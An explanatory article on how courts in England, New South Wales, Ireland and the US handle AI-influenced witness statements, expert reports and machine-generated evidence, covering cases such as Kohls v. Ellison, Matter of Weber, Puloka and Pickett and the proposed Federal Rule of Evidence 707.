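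The Council also placed less emphasis on naming AI tools. In February, it proposed that experts should always name them, although it worried that doing so might seem to shift responsibility from a lawyer to the software. In November, Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who helped lead the working group, told a conference of expert witnesses that the declaration might cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate, but would name the tool only "exceptionally". *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Smith urged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately.

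Smith's speech did not change the rules. The recommendations have no legal force unless the rule-makers adopt them, and no step towards adoption had become public by early December 2026. For now, English courts rely on the existing rules on witnesses' own words and experts' duties.

### Is "influence" too vague?

Lawyers quickly objected to the word "influenced". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their concern that it could cover even routine preparation and research. Suppose a solicitor has AI summarize 2,000 emails, chooses questions from the summary, and writes down the witness's answers by hand. The software wrote none of the statement, but a different summary might have led to different questions. The same problem arises if the witness reads an AI-generated timeline before the interview.

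During the consultation, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words, but it opposed the declaration because the documents a witness relies on may come from AI, Legal Futures reports. A patient who checks a date in hospital notes might have no way of knowing that software had drafted them.

According to Legal Futures, the working group stressed that it was concerned with what AI does to the statement, not with whether someone used AI or which tool they chose. This answers part of the objection, because nobody has to decide whether a spellchecker or a search engine counts as AI, a question that has caused much trouble for disclosure rules on briefs. A witness can sign a statement if the tool only corrected its spelling.

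A witness can judge how AI influenced a statement only by knowing what it would have said without the tool. Someone whose memory has shifted after reading an AI-generated timeline is badly placed to know that. The interim report's list of verbs was narrower and easier to apply, since a witness can usually say whether software rephrased a sentence. The declaration could also ask about facts instead of influence, such as whether software wrote or reworded any part of the statement, and whether the witness read an AI-generated account of the events before giving their own. A yes to the second question needn't exclude the evidence, but the cross-examiner would then know what to ask for.

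The interim report treated transcription as an administrative use that needs no declaration. Yet *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". Many of these tools also summarize conversations, and a summary replaces the speaker's words. An exemption would be safer if it covered only word-for-word transcripts that someone had checked against the audio.

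### New South Wales and Ireland

The Supreme Court of New South Wales restricts the use of AI in witness evidence through a binding practice note, SC Gen 23. The version that took effect on February 3, 2025 prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements and other material meant to reflect a witness's own evidence. It also prohibits using AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase that evidence, and requires the affidavit or statement to say that AI did not generate its content. The court may have amended the note since then, and its website would show any changes.

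Experts in New South Wales need the court's permission before they use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. The application must identify the program and version, the proposed use, its benefits and the documents the expert will give the program. An expert who gets permission must say in the report which parts involved AI and keep a record of the prompts and settings.

Requiring experts to ask for permission before using AI has an advantage over a declaration at the end, because the expert knows from the start that somebody may want to see the prompts. But applying for permission takes time and money, and the other side can use the application to start a dispute before the report exists. The Civil Justice Council rejected a general requirement to ask for permission. For experts, a duty to keep the same records without applying first would preserve most of the benefit.

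Ireland requires a declaration from witnesses but has no permission stage. Since September 1, 2026, affidavits and witness statements intended as evidence in the High Court must include a declaration about generative AI in one of their opening paragraphs, according to DSBA's *Notice* (2026). The practice direction, HC 142, requires lawyers, witnesses, experts and parties to verify material they create with generative AI (Irish Legal News, *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*). It is too soon to tell whether witnesses make the declaration accurately.

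The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia also issued a practice direction in May 2026 that covers experts the parties hire privately, according to its *Practice and procedure update* (2026).

### The misinformation expert in Kohls v. Ellison

Minnesota passed a law against using deepfakes to influence elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and a state legislator challenged it in federal court. To defend the law, the state's attorney general filed a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation and technology. The declaration, which Hancock signed under penalty of perjury, cited two academic articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

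Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help with the drafting. He explained that he had written "cite" in his notes as a reminder to add a reference later, and that the model had apparently treated it as an instruction and supplied one. He stood by the substance of his opinion, and the attorney general asked to file a corrected version.

In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration. She faulted Hancock for signing a sworn document without checking its sources, although he normally used reference software to check citations in his academic work. She did not object to experts using AI for research. She wrote that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court. She also suggested that the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires of lawyers may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

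A judge relies on experts partly because they have read work that the judge hasn't. Once an expert has cited articles that don't exist, the judge would have to check the rest of the declaration too, which defeats the main reason for having an expert. That supports excluding the whole declaration, although exclusion was harsh if the errors were confined to three references, since other research might have supported every point. Provinzino also refused that day to block the Minnesota law while the case continued, so the state won that ruling without Hancock's evidence.

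The faults in Kohls were the easiest kind to find, because anyone can search for a cited article. It is harder to tell when an expert has let a chatbot weigh the evidence and adopted its conclusion, since the report's references may all be correct. Smith sees this reliance on AI as the central danger, and described it as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

That danger was more apparent in Cornwall Council v M (2026), an English family case. An independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later supplement. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and couldn't give it much weight. The judge still kept the report in evidence, whereas Provinzino excluded Hancock's. In a family case, a court that discounts or excludes the main assessment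 of a parent has to decide where a child will live on thinner evidence or wait for another expert.

Experts' attitudes suggest that more cases like these will follow. In a 2025 survey of 525 experts by the training company Bond Solon, 20% had used AI in their expert work. *AI*, the law firm Kennedys' article on the survey, adds that 89% wanted specific guidance and 14% would accept work from a solicitor who insisted on providing an AI-generated draft report. The last figure is more worrying than the first, because an expert who starts from a solicitor's draft has to work backward to an independent opinion, whether a person or AI wrote the draft.

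### Three answers in Matter of Weber

Matter of Weber involved a much simpler use of AI. It was decided in October 2024 by a court in Saratoga County, New York, that handles estates and trusts. A beneficiary complained that a trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas when she should have sold it and invested the money. His damages expert had calculated what the investment would have earned and used Copilot to check the figures. On the witness stand, the expert couldn't remember what he had typed into Copilot, say what sources it had used or explain how it reached its answers.

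Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot on three computers what $250,000 invested in a named Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. He got three different answers, none of which matched the expert's figure: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

The highest and lowest answers differ by about 0.3%. That would hardly matter in a rough estimate, but the question has one correct answer once someone specifies the fund's prices, fees and treatment of dividends, and a spreadsheet would produce it every time. Chatbots choose among likely next words, so the same question can produce different wording and numbers. Many current products use a separate program for arithmetic, which makes the calculations more reliable, but that program can still receive the wrong prices.

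Schopf's experiment was a good way to expose a problem, but three matching answers wouldn't have been good evidence that Copilot was reliable, because it could have used the wrong fund or ignored taxes each time. The judge also couldn't repeat the expert's own check, because the expert hadn't kept the prompt. That missing record was the most important fault in the evidence, and it would have been just as serious if Copilot had been right.

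Schopf rejected the expert's calculations for other reasons too. He held that lawyers must tell the court before offering evidence generated by AI, and that the court should hold a hearing under New York's general-acceptance test before admitting it. His decision doesn't bind other New York courts. Holding a hearing every time an expert uses a chatbot to check a sum they can redo on paper seems excessive. If the figure matters, it's simplest to have the expert redo it.

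Weber is also a difficult case for the newer rules. If Copilot had only confirmed a figure the expert had already reached, it might not have "influenced" the report's content in the Civil Justice Council's sense, and checking a number might not count as preparing a report in New South Wales. But an expert who tells the court that a calculation was double-checked is asking the judge to rely on that check.

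### What to ask an expert who used AI

A judge should first ask which tool the expert used, which version, and when. "Copilot" covers several products, and its maker can change the model behind any of them between the report and the trial. MFMac (2026), a Scottish law firm, says that expert witnesses should also know what the tool is designed to do, how it generates its output and what data it processes. An expert should know, for example, whether the tool searched the web or worked only from the case documents, but doesn't need to explain the mathematics of a language model.

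The court also needs to know what the expert gave the AI tool. The exact prompt matters because it may have suggested the answer. For example, a surveyor who asks "Why did the builder's poor work cause this leak?" instead of asking for possible causes has assumed the main point in dispute. The expert should also list the documents they uploaded, since a summary of a patient's records is unreliable if half the records were missing. If the prompt contained confidential material or a lawyer's advice, the judge may need to limit who sees it.

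The judge can then ask what the expert checked, and against what. An expert who answers only "I reviewed the output carefully" has told the judge very little. Hancock could have opened each article, and the expert in Weber could have recalculated the return from the fund's published prices. For a summary of long records, the expert should have read the passages behind every point that affects the opinion and looked for important facts that the tool left out. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check because both may make the same mistake.

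Finally, others should be able to repeat the result. The expert can run the saved prompt several times with the same documents and report how much the answers vary. The wording can differ, but an expert shouldn't base an opinion on a conclusion that changes from "probably negligent" to "probably not" between runs. If the company has withdrawn the model, the expert should be able to reach the result by another method. Repeating a result shows only that it is stable, so the judge still needs a reason to think it is correct.

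The more the opinion depends on the tool, the more the answers should affect the evidence. If a surveyor used AI to arrange photographs by date, a vague memory of the prompt hardly matters. If the surveyor used it to decide what caused the leak, the judge can ask them to explain the cause again from the photographs and measurements alone, to check that they have an opinion of their own to defend in cross-examination. A surveyor who can't do this is only passing on the software's conclusion, and in a US federal court should have to show under Rule 702 that the software's method is reliable.

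## Deciding whether machine output is reliable enough to admit

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts, so a surveyor who relies on software when testifying as an expert has to satisfy it. A police technician who prints out a program's output may not have to, because the technician doesn't claim to be an expert. Federal rule-makers have spent more than three years deciding whether this gap needs a new rule.

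### The gap in the federal rules

Suppose a shop camera films a robber, and a police technician runs a still from the film through a face-search program, which returns a photograph of a man named Cole. If an expert testifies that the program identified Cole, Rule 702 requires the prosecution to show that the program's method is more likely than not reliable and that the expert applied it reliably. If the technician testifies instead, she can say only that she uploaded the still and the program returned Cole's photograph. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to her testimony. The rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court, probably doesn't help Cole, because its remedy is cross-examination and a program can't be cross-examined.

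The remaining rules concern authentication. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the prosecution can authenticate the printout with evidence that describes the system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets the prosecution do this without calling a witness, by giving Cole notice and a certificate about the system signed by a qualified person. Judges ordinarily apply the sufficient-evidence standard to authenticity, so the word of someone who has used the program for years might be enough to show that it is accurate. The official note to Rule 902(13) says that an opponent who receives a certificate can still object that the information is unreliable, but it is less clear which rule would require the judge to uphold that objection.

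Rule 901(b)(9) is also only one example of how to authenticate evidence, so a proponent can use another method. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses whether rule-makers might repeal the provision. A reasonable argument for repeal is that the provision puts a question about reliability into a rule about authenticity. But repealing it without a replacement would remove one of the few references to accuracy that apply to output offered without an expert. Under the Committee's draft, by contrast, output that passed the reliability test would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would no longer be enough to get it admitted.

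### What a face match proves

Even if the printout is authentic and the program works exactly as its maker says, the match may be weak evidence. Suppose the police database holds one million photographs, each of a different person. Suppose also that the program has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, meaning that it wrongly reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons between different people. The program compares the still with every photograph, so the expected number of innocent people who match is:

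1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the robber is in the database and the program finds him, there are about 11 candidates, so one picked at random has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being the robber. Usually nobody knows whether the robber is in the database. If there is only an even chance that he is, the figure falls to about 5%.

The "1 in 100,000" figure is the chance that the program would match a particular innocent person. A jury that hears it may think there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that Cole is innocent, but the chance that a matched person is innocent is very different.

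| False match rate | Innocent people expected to match | Chance that a matching person is the robber, if he is in the database | Same chance, if he is as likely as not to be in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 91% | 83% |

The table assumes that the program never misses the robber. In practice, an operator lowers the false match rate by requiring a closer resemblance, which also makes the program miss the right person more often. But a program that ranks its candidates tends to put the right person near the top, so the first name on the list is more likely to be the robber than one picked from it at random. The number of false matches depends on the size of the database as much as on the program. With ten million photographs and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, about 100 innocent people would match.

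The match is still useful. Before the search, Cole was one of a million people in a database, and now he is one of about 11 candidates. Suppose the police then get records showing that his phone was on the shop's street during the robbery, which would be true of one person in 1,000 in the database. Among ten innocent candidates, the expected number with such records is 0.01. Even if there was only an even chance that the robber was in the database, the match and the phone records together make it about 98% likely that Cole is the robber. A shop assistant picking Cole out of a lineup would add much less, because the program chose him for looking like the robber, and an innocent lookalike could fool the assistant too.

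If the police already suspected Cole for other reasons and compared the still with his photograph alone, a match would be much stronger evidence, because an innocent man would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. So a judge needs to know how many photographs the program searched, and a printout showing one face may not include that number.

### From the August 2025 draft to the May 2026 redraft

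The Committee drafted a separate Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which had just changed in 2023 and covers experts of every kind. It voted eight to one to publish the draft for comment, without any presumption that it should become law, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The judiciary's Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, agreed in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* quotes the evidence committee's own chair, Judge Jesse Furman, as saying, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved."

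The two-sentence draft published that August applied the requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

Nobody had submitted a comment by November 5, 2025. The comment period closed on February 16, 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 comments, along with testimony from two hearings. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some wanted a notice requirement. Some thought courts should never admit AI output without an expert to vouch for it, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the Committee settled on a longer version.

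| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | A "product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert |
| Test | Rule 702's four requirements, by cross-reference | The same four, written out |
| Is an expert needed to get it admitted? | Not stated | Ordinarily yes; other proof in "exceptional circumstances" |
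| Notice to the other side | None required | Reasonable notice, or the evidence is inadmissible |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts beyond reasonable dispute, which a judge can accept without proof |
| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 federal law on AI |

Although the rule covers evidence offered without an expert, the proponent would ordinarily need one, perhaps only to persuade the judge to admit the output. The proponent could then put the output before the jury without calling the expert again. The draft note acknowledges that this would make it harder for the jury to judge how much weight to give the output. It suggests that opponents could call their own expert, introduce reports and data, or show that the program had given inconsistent results. Cole's lawyer might show, for example, that the program ranked a different man first when given a slightly cropped version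 of the still. The note also recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, but that instruction wouldn't tell them how many innocent people a search like Cole's would be expected to match.

The definition of AI could cause more trouble than the expert requirement. It covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", given objectives that people have set. This includes a great deal of ordinary software, although the draft rule would apply only to conclusions that would need an expert if a person gave them. The definition might also miss software that the rule should cover. Some programs calculate how much more likely a DNA mixture is if the defendant contributed to it, and a prosecutor could argue that the resulting statistic isn't a prediction, a recommendation or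 a decision. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). Judges would then not have to decide whether a DNA program is AI, because its answer is a conclusion either way.

The redraft also says the proponent "must establish" reliability without giving the standard of proof. The note specifies a preponderance of the evidence, but omitting that standard from the text of Rule 702 caused trouble before 2023. The Committee's separate proposal to write the standard into Rule 104(a) would solve this problem for Rule 707 too.

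### Who wants the rule

The Justice Department has opposed Rule 707 from the start and cast the only vote against publishing it. In a letter to the Committee, the Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and said the rule was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". It argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence and included a flowchart to support this.

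This argument has some merit. A judge could treat a technician's report of a face match as expert opinion and apply Rule 702. A judge can also exclude evidence whose potential to mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value. But the outcome depends on how each judge reads these rules, and a defendant whose judge reads Rule 702 narrowly gets no reliability hearing. The Department also has a stake in the result, because its prosecutors would have to meet the new test.

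The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Counting published rulings can't settle this disagreement, because a defense lawyer who doesn't know there is a ground for objecting to a face match won't object, and the judge will have no objection to rule on.

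Groups that usually side with corporate defendants were doubtful for a different reason. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) applauded the goal but urged the Committee to reject the text, which it thought would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A common worry was that a rule setting conditions for AI output without an expert would look like permission to leave the expert out. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". The redraft largely meets this objection by normally requiring an expert. It doesn't fully answer Lawyers for Civil Justice. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, the group still wanted the Committee to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test admitted output at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

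Law360 reports that plaintiffs' lawyers at the hearings sometimes raised concerns similar to the defense bar's about applying Rule 702's standards to AI output. Either side in a civil case may want to use a program's output and may have to pay for an expert to defend it. The American College of Trial Lawyers, whose members try cases for both sides, endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony.

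### Where the rule stands

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the Committee chose not to publish the redraft for comment and decided to present it first to technology experts and lawyers at its fall meeting. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) described this as a decision to "dramatically delay action".

The Committee scheduled that meeting for October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. It is unclear whether the members voted there. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. It does not say that they have abandoned Rule 707.

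The Committee has accepted that reviving the rule would require another round of public comment on the revised text. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date for any version more than three years away. Until then, federal judges must assess a technician's printout under the existing rules.

### A procedure for the judge

The draft note to Rule 707 lists what a judge should consider, and a judge can already use that list for a reliability objection under Rule 702 or another rule. The judge should first have the proponent write down exactly what the output is supposed to prove. "The program listed Cole among the people who most resemble the robber" needs much less support than "Cole is the robber". The note warns about using a system for a purpose its makers didn't intend. If the police bought the program to generate leads, its maker may never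 have tested whether it can identify someone well enough for a trial.

The next step, as described in the note, is to check whether the program's training data represents the population involved in the case. If few of the training photographs showed people of the robber's age or ancestry, the program may be worse at telling such people apart. An average error rate can hide this. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 overall but 1 in 10,000 for photographs of people like the robber, the search of a million photographs would produce about 100 innocent candidates instead of ten.

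The judge should then ask whether anyone has validated the program in conditions like those of the case. A shop camera near the ceiling may capture a face at an angle, in poor light and partly under a hood. Tests on passport photographs are weak evidence of how well the program handles such an image. The version and settings also matter, because loosening the threshold for a match changes the program's error rate.

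The next questions in the note are what the system keeps, what it deletes and whether someone can reproduce or audit the result. For a face search, the police should keep the original still, the version the technician uploaded, the program's version and settings, and the full list of candidates with their scores. The uploaded version matters because brightening the still or filling in a hidden part of the face changes what the program compares. Cole's lawyer needs the full list because the other candidates are also possible suspects. The police should save the results when they run the search, because the database will have changed by the time of trial and a repeat search could give a different list even if the program is working properly.

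The judge should also find out who tested the system. A developer has a reason to choose favorable tests and publish the good results, so under the note, the judge considers whether anyone independent has evaluated the system and whether independent evaluators and the opponent can access it. Access is often the hardest item to get, particularly if the developer treats the program as a trade secret.

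Finally, the judge should consider whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works. The note's benchmark is what a human expert would have to disclose. If the technician can't supply that information, someone who understands the system should. This is a practical reason for the redraft's presumption that the proponent needs an expert.

A poor answer to one of these questions doesn't always mean the judge should exclude everything. Some judges have responded to doubts about firearms comparison by limiting what examiners may say, and the same could work here. The prosecution might explain that a computer search led the police to Cole, without telling the jury that the program had identified him. Jurors may still assume that a computer search is more precise than it is, so if the prosecution has other strong evidence, it may be better not to mention the search.

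### What a validation study has to show

A proponent who offers a validation study should be able to say how many tests it included, because a perfect score on a small study is weak evidence of a low error rate. Suppose a program makes no false matches in 300 comparisons between different people. If it falsely matched 1% of such pairs on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The study therefore can't comfortably rule out a 1% rate, which would produce about 10,000 false matches in a search of a million photographs.

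As a rough rule, when a study finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of independent tests. To support a claimed false match rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. Comparing 1,000 photographs with one another produces 499,500 pairs, but the results aren't independent because each face appears in 999 of them. A study of only 1,000 people may also include few of the lookalikes that cause false matches in a large database.

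The study should also test the whole search, because single comparisons don't show how often the person at the top of the list is the right one. Researchers could take stills from cameras like the shop's, showing people whose identity they know, and search for them in a database as large as the police database. In some of the searches, they should leave the right person out of the database. A program that always returns its closest match will name an innocent person in every one of those searches, and researchers won't see this problem unless they include them.

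If a technician chooses among the candidates, the study should include technicians. A good technician might reject most of the wrong faces, but might also trust the program's first choice and stop looking. The researchers should also report how many images they discarded as too poor to search. Leaving out hard images lowers the measured error rate, just as "inconclusive" answers do in firearms studies. The still from the robbery may be the kind of image they left out.

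Few police departments could run a study like this for every case, and they shouldn't have to. One good independent study of a program, repeated after major updates, could serve many courts. The judge in each case would then decide only whether the still and the search were similar enough to those in the study.

### Can a low error rate replace an explanation?

Some systems are very hard for anyone to explain. The draft note says this happens because "the machine has developed the ability to program itself", which is a little misleading. In a typical face-recognition program, training adjusts millions of numbers until the program does well on examples. The developers can describe the training process and read every number, but they may not be able to say why those numbers lead the program to match two faces.

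According to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Judge Richard Sullivan, who was then on the Committee, said the traditional Daubert analysis won't work if no witness can explain how a machine learned, but "This doesn't mean it's not reliable." He took this as a reason to write a rule. Under the draft note, if nobody can explain a process, the court should usually find that the proponent hasn't shown it to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this with an expert who describes the training and with validation studies that show a low error rate.

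The argument for accepting a low error rate as evidence of reliability is that it measures how often the method gets the answer right, which is what the court wants to know. People can't fully explain how they recognize a friend's face, yet courts let them testify about it. Explanations can also mislead. FBI hair examiners could explain their comparisons fluently, and for decades those explanations helped them present untested claims to juries.

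The argument against relying on an error rate alone is that it is an average over the cases in a study, while the court has to decide about a case outside that study. Suppose a developer trains a program to detect forged signatures, and all the forgeries in the training collection came from the same scanner. The program might learn to recognize faint marks left by the scanner instead of features of the handwriting. It would do extremely well on more signatures from the same collection, then fail in court on a forgery scanned elsewhere. An engineer who could explain what the program relied on would spot this problem, which the error rate alone would not reveal.

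But a study that used signatures from several other scanners would also have exposed the fault. This suggests that courts can accept a low error rate in place of an explanation if independent researchers measured it on enough samples, in conditions close to those of the case. The more the case differs from the study, the more the judge needs someone who can explain why the differences wouldn't matter. If nobody can, the study doesn't show that the program works on the evidence before the court.

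Under the same approach, courts have little reason to rely on a chatbot's explanation of its own answer. The chatbot produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by generating likely text, so even a well-written explanation isn't independent evidence of how the chatbot reached its conclusion.

### Washington v. Puloka

In Washington v. Puloka (2024), a state trial judge near Seattle excluded a video that the defense had enhanced with AI. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with murdering three people in a shooting outside a bar. A bystander had filmed part of it on a phone, and the defense wanted the jury to see a sharper version a video editor had made with commercial software from Topaz Labs.

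Ordinary enlargement spreads an image's existing detail over more pixels. The AI software instead adds detail it predicts from its training images. The result can look much clearer than the original even where the prediction is wrong. This is a serious problem in a shooting case, where the position of a hand or the shape of an object may determine who was acting in self-defense.

Washington State still uses the Frye test, so Judge Leroy McCullough asked whether the relevant experts generally accepted the method used to enhance the video. He looked to forensic video analysts, who hadn't accepted it, and gave little weight to its popularity among people who make videos for other purposes. His choice of experts largely decided the result. He also thought the enhanced video could confuse the jury and lead to a time-consuming dispute about how the software worked.

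Rule 707 wouldn't have applied even in federal court, because the defense did offer an expert. A federal judge would have applied Rule 702, probably with the same result, since the defense would have needed evidence that the software added the right details. Researchers could test this fairly easily by filming people holding phones, keys and guns, reducing the footage to the quality of the bystander's video, running it through the software and counting how often an object changed, appeared or disappeared. If the software rarely made such mistakes on footage that poor, a judge would have a good reason to admit the enhanced version alongside the original.

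## Letting the other side test the software

Anyone can buy the Topaz software that sharpened the Puloka video and try it on their own footage. Forensic software is often much harder to get. Its makers sell it to police laboratories, keep the code secret and sometimes supply the expert witness. A defendant who wants to test such a program may have to ask a judge for the means to do so.

### What takes the place of cross-examination

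Nobody can cross-examine a program, but some courts have accepted testimony from its developer as enough. In 2019 a New York appeals court held that the report from the DNA program TrueAllele was a statement the defendant had a right to confront. The court treated Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, as the person who had made the statement, and he was available for questioning. Perlin can explain what he meant the program to do, but he can't tell a jury about a mistake in the code that he hasn't noticed.

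The opponent therefore needs materials as well as a witness.

| What the opponent gets | What it can reveal | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before trial | That software played a part, and which version | Almost nothing |
| Design documents, bug reports and change logs | Known faults, and changes since the last validation study | Some staff time, and a possible fight over secrecy |
| A working copy | Whether small changes to the input or settings change the answer | A license, computing time and someone who can run it |
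| Source code, the instructions that programmers write | Steps the documents leave out, and mistakes that rarely show | Weeks or months of expert work, and some risk to trade secrets |
| Independent tests on samples with known answers | How often the program is wrong, and in what conditions | A great deal, though many cases can share the results |

Bug reports and change logs are probably the best value. The developer already has them, and they tell an expert where to start.

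### What a likelihood ratio measures

Court disputes over access to the software have mostly involved DNA mixtures. A laboratory examines places in a person's DNA, called markers, where people differ. Everyone has two variants at each marker, one from each parent. With a good sample from one person, an analyst can read the variants and compare them with a suspect's. A swab from a gun may hold traces of several people. Some of their variants go missing because there is so little DNA, and contamination or the process of copying the DNA can add others that don't belong.

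Probabilistic genotyping software models these effects and reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the laboratory's results if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unrelated person contributed instead

Suppose a clean sample from one person shows variants 12 and 15 at a marker, and the defendant has both. If he left the sample, the laboratory should see this result, so the top number of the ratio is 1. If 10% of the variants at this marker in the population are 12s and 5% are 15s, an unrelated person has this pair with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01. The ratio is therefore 1 / 0.01 = 100. Three independent markers with that ratio give a combined ratio of 100 × 100 × 100, or one million.

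The ratio compares the probability of the DNA results under each explanation. It doesn't mean that the defendant is a million times more likely than someone else to have left the DNA, because that also depends on the other evidence. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the appeals judges mistakenly described the ratio as comparing the probability that one person contributed with the probability that another did.

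### Why two programs can disagree

Suppose the sample is so faint that the laboratory sees only variant 12. The defendant has 12 and 15, so if he left the sample, his 15 must have gone missing. Program A assumes that any variant has a 10% chance of going missing, and program B assumes 40%.

| | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of seeing only 12 if the defendant left the DNA | 9% | 24% |
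| Chance of seeing only 12 if an unrelated person left it | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Likelihood ratio for this marker | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Ratio for ten markers like this one | about 240,000 | about 4.7 million |

The first row multiplies the chance that variant 12 appears by the chance that variant 15 doesn't. The second row combines two groups of people. About 1% have two copies of variant 12, which appears unless both copies go missing. Another 18% have one copy, which would have to appear while their other variant goes missing.

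Neither program has a bug. But if a million other men could equally well have left the DNA and there is no other evidence, program A's ratio implies about a 19% chance that the defendant was the source, while program B's implies about 82%.

Real programs involve many more choices, such as how to tell a faint variant from noise. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer and Pickett's expert, described dozens or hundreds of parameters. Programs that rely on random simulation can also give a somewhat different ratio each time they run on the same data.

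The correct ratio for a crime scene sample depends on the assumptions, so nobody can look it up. Researchers can still test a program with mixtures whose contributors they know. If the program's ratios are sound, people who didn't contribute should get a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most one comparison in 1,000. If this happens more often, the program is overstating the evidence.

### State v. Pickett

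In April 2017 two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man and found two guns and a ski mask nearby. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor to analyze that way. Prosecutors sent the data to Perlin's company, Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele software linked Pickett to one of the guns but did not link the other man to any of the items.

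At the time, New Jersey used the Frye test in criminal cases, and no court there had accepted TrueAllele. Before cross-examining Perlin at the hearing, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Perlin replied that it had about 170,000 lines, which would take someone eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He offered to let an expert inspect it if the expert worked under video surveillance, took notes only by hand and accepted an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. The company later relaxed some terms but still required handwritten notes. The trial judge refused to order more than the company had offered.

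The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that when prosecutors rely on novel DNA software, a defendant who shows a particular need for the source code and development records can have them under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else special to the case. Pickett succeeded largely because of a 24-page declaration from Adams. In an earlier case, the same court had set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a ballistics scanner because the defendant had offered nothing concrete to justify it.

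Prosecutors cited 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Upturn, a group that works on fairness in technology, told the court that every study predated the version used in Pickett's case. Eighteen courts had already refused to order independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on the first ruling, which had accepted Perlin's own assurance that validation studies were enough.

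### What reviewers found in FST and STRmix

The judges relied heavily on what had happened with two other programs. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code, Adams and others found that FST dropped a marker from the calculation, without notifying the user, when certain variant frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The published papers and validation records didn't mention this step, and programmers may have added it after a validation study. If so, the study had tested a different version from the one that produced evidence for trials. The medical examiner's office later stopped using FST.

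The New Jersey judges wrote that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt as a result, but the hidden step alone doesn't prove that, because dropping a marker can raise or lower the result. Suppose three markers have ratios of 10, 10 and 0.1, which multiply to 10. Dropping the third marker raises the product to 100, but dropping one of the others lowers it to 1. Finding the step's overall effect would require rerunning many old cases with and without it. The court also took its account mostly from FST's critics. Still, defendants needed to know about the step, and ordinary tests of the program might never have revealed it.

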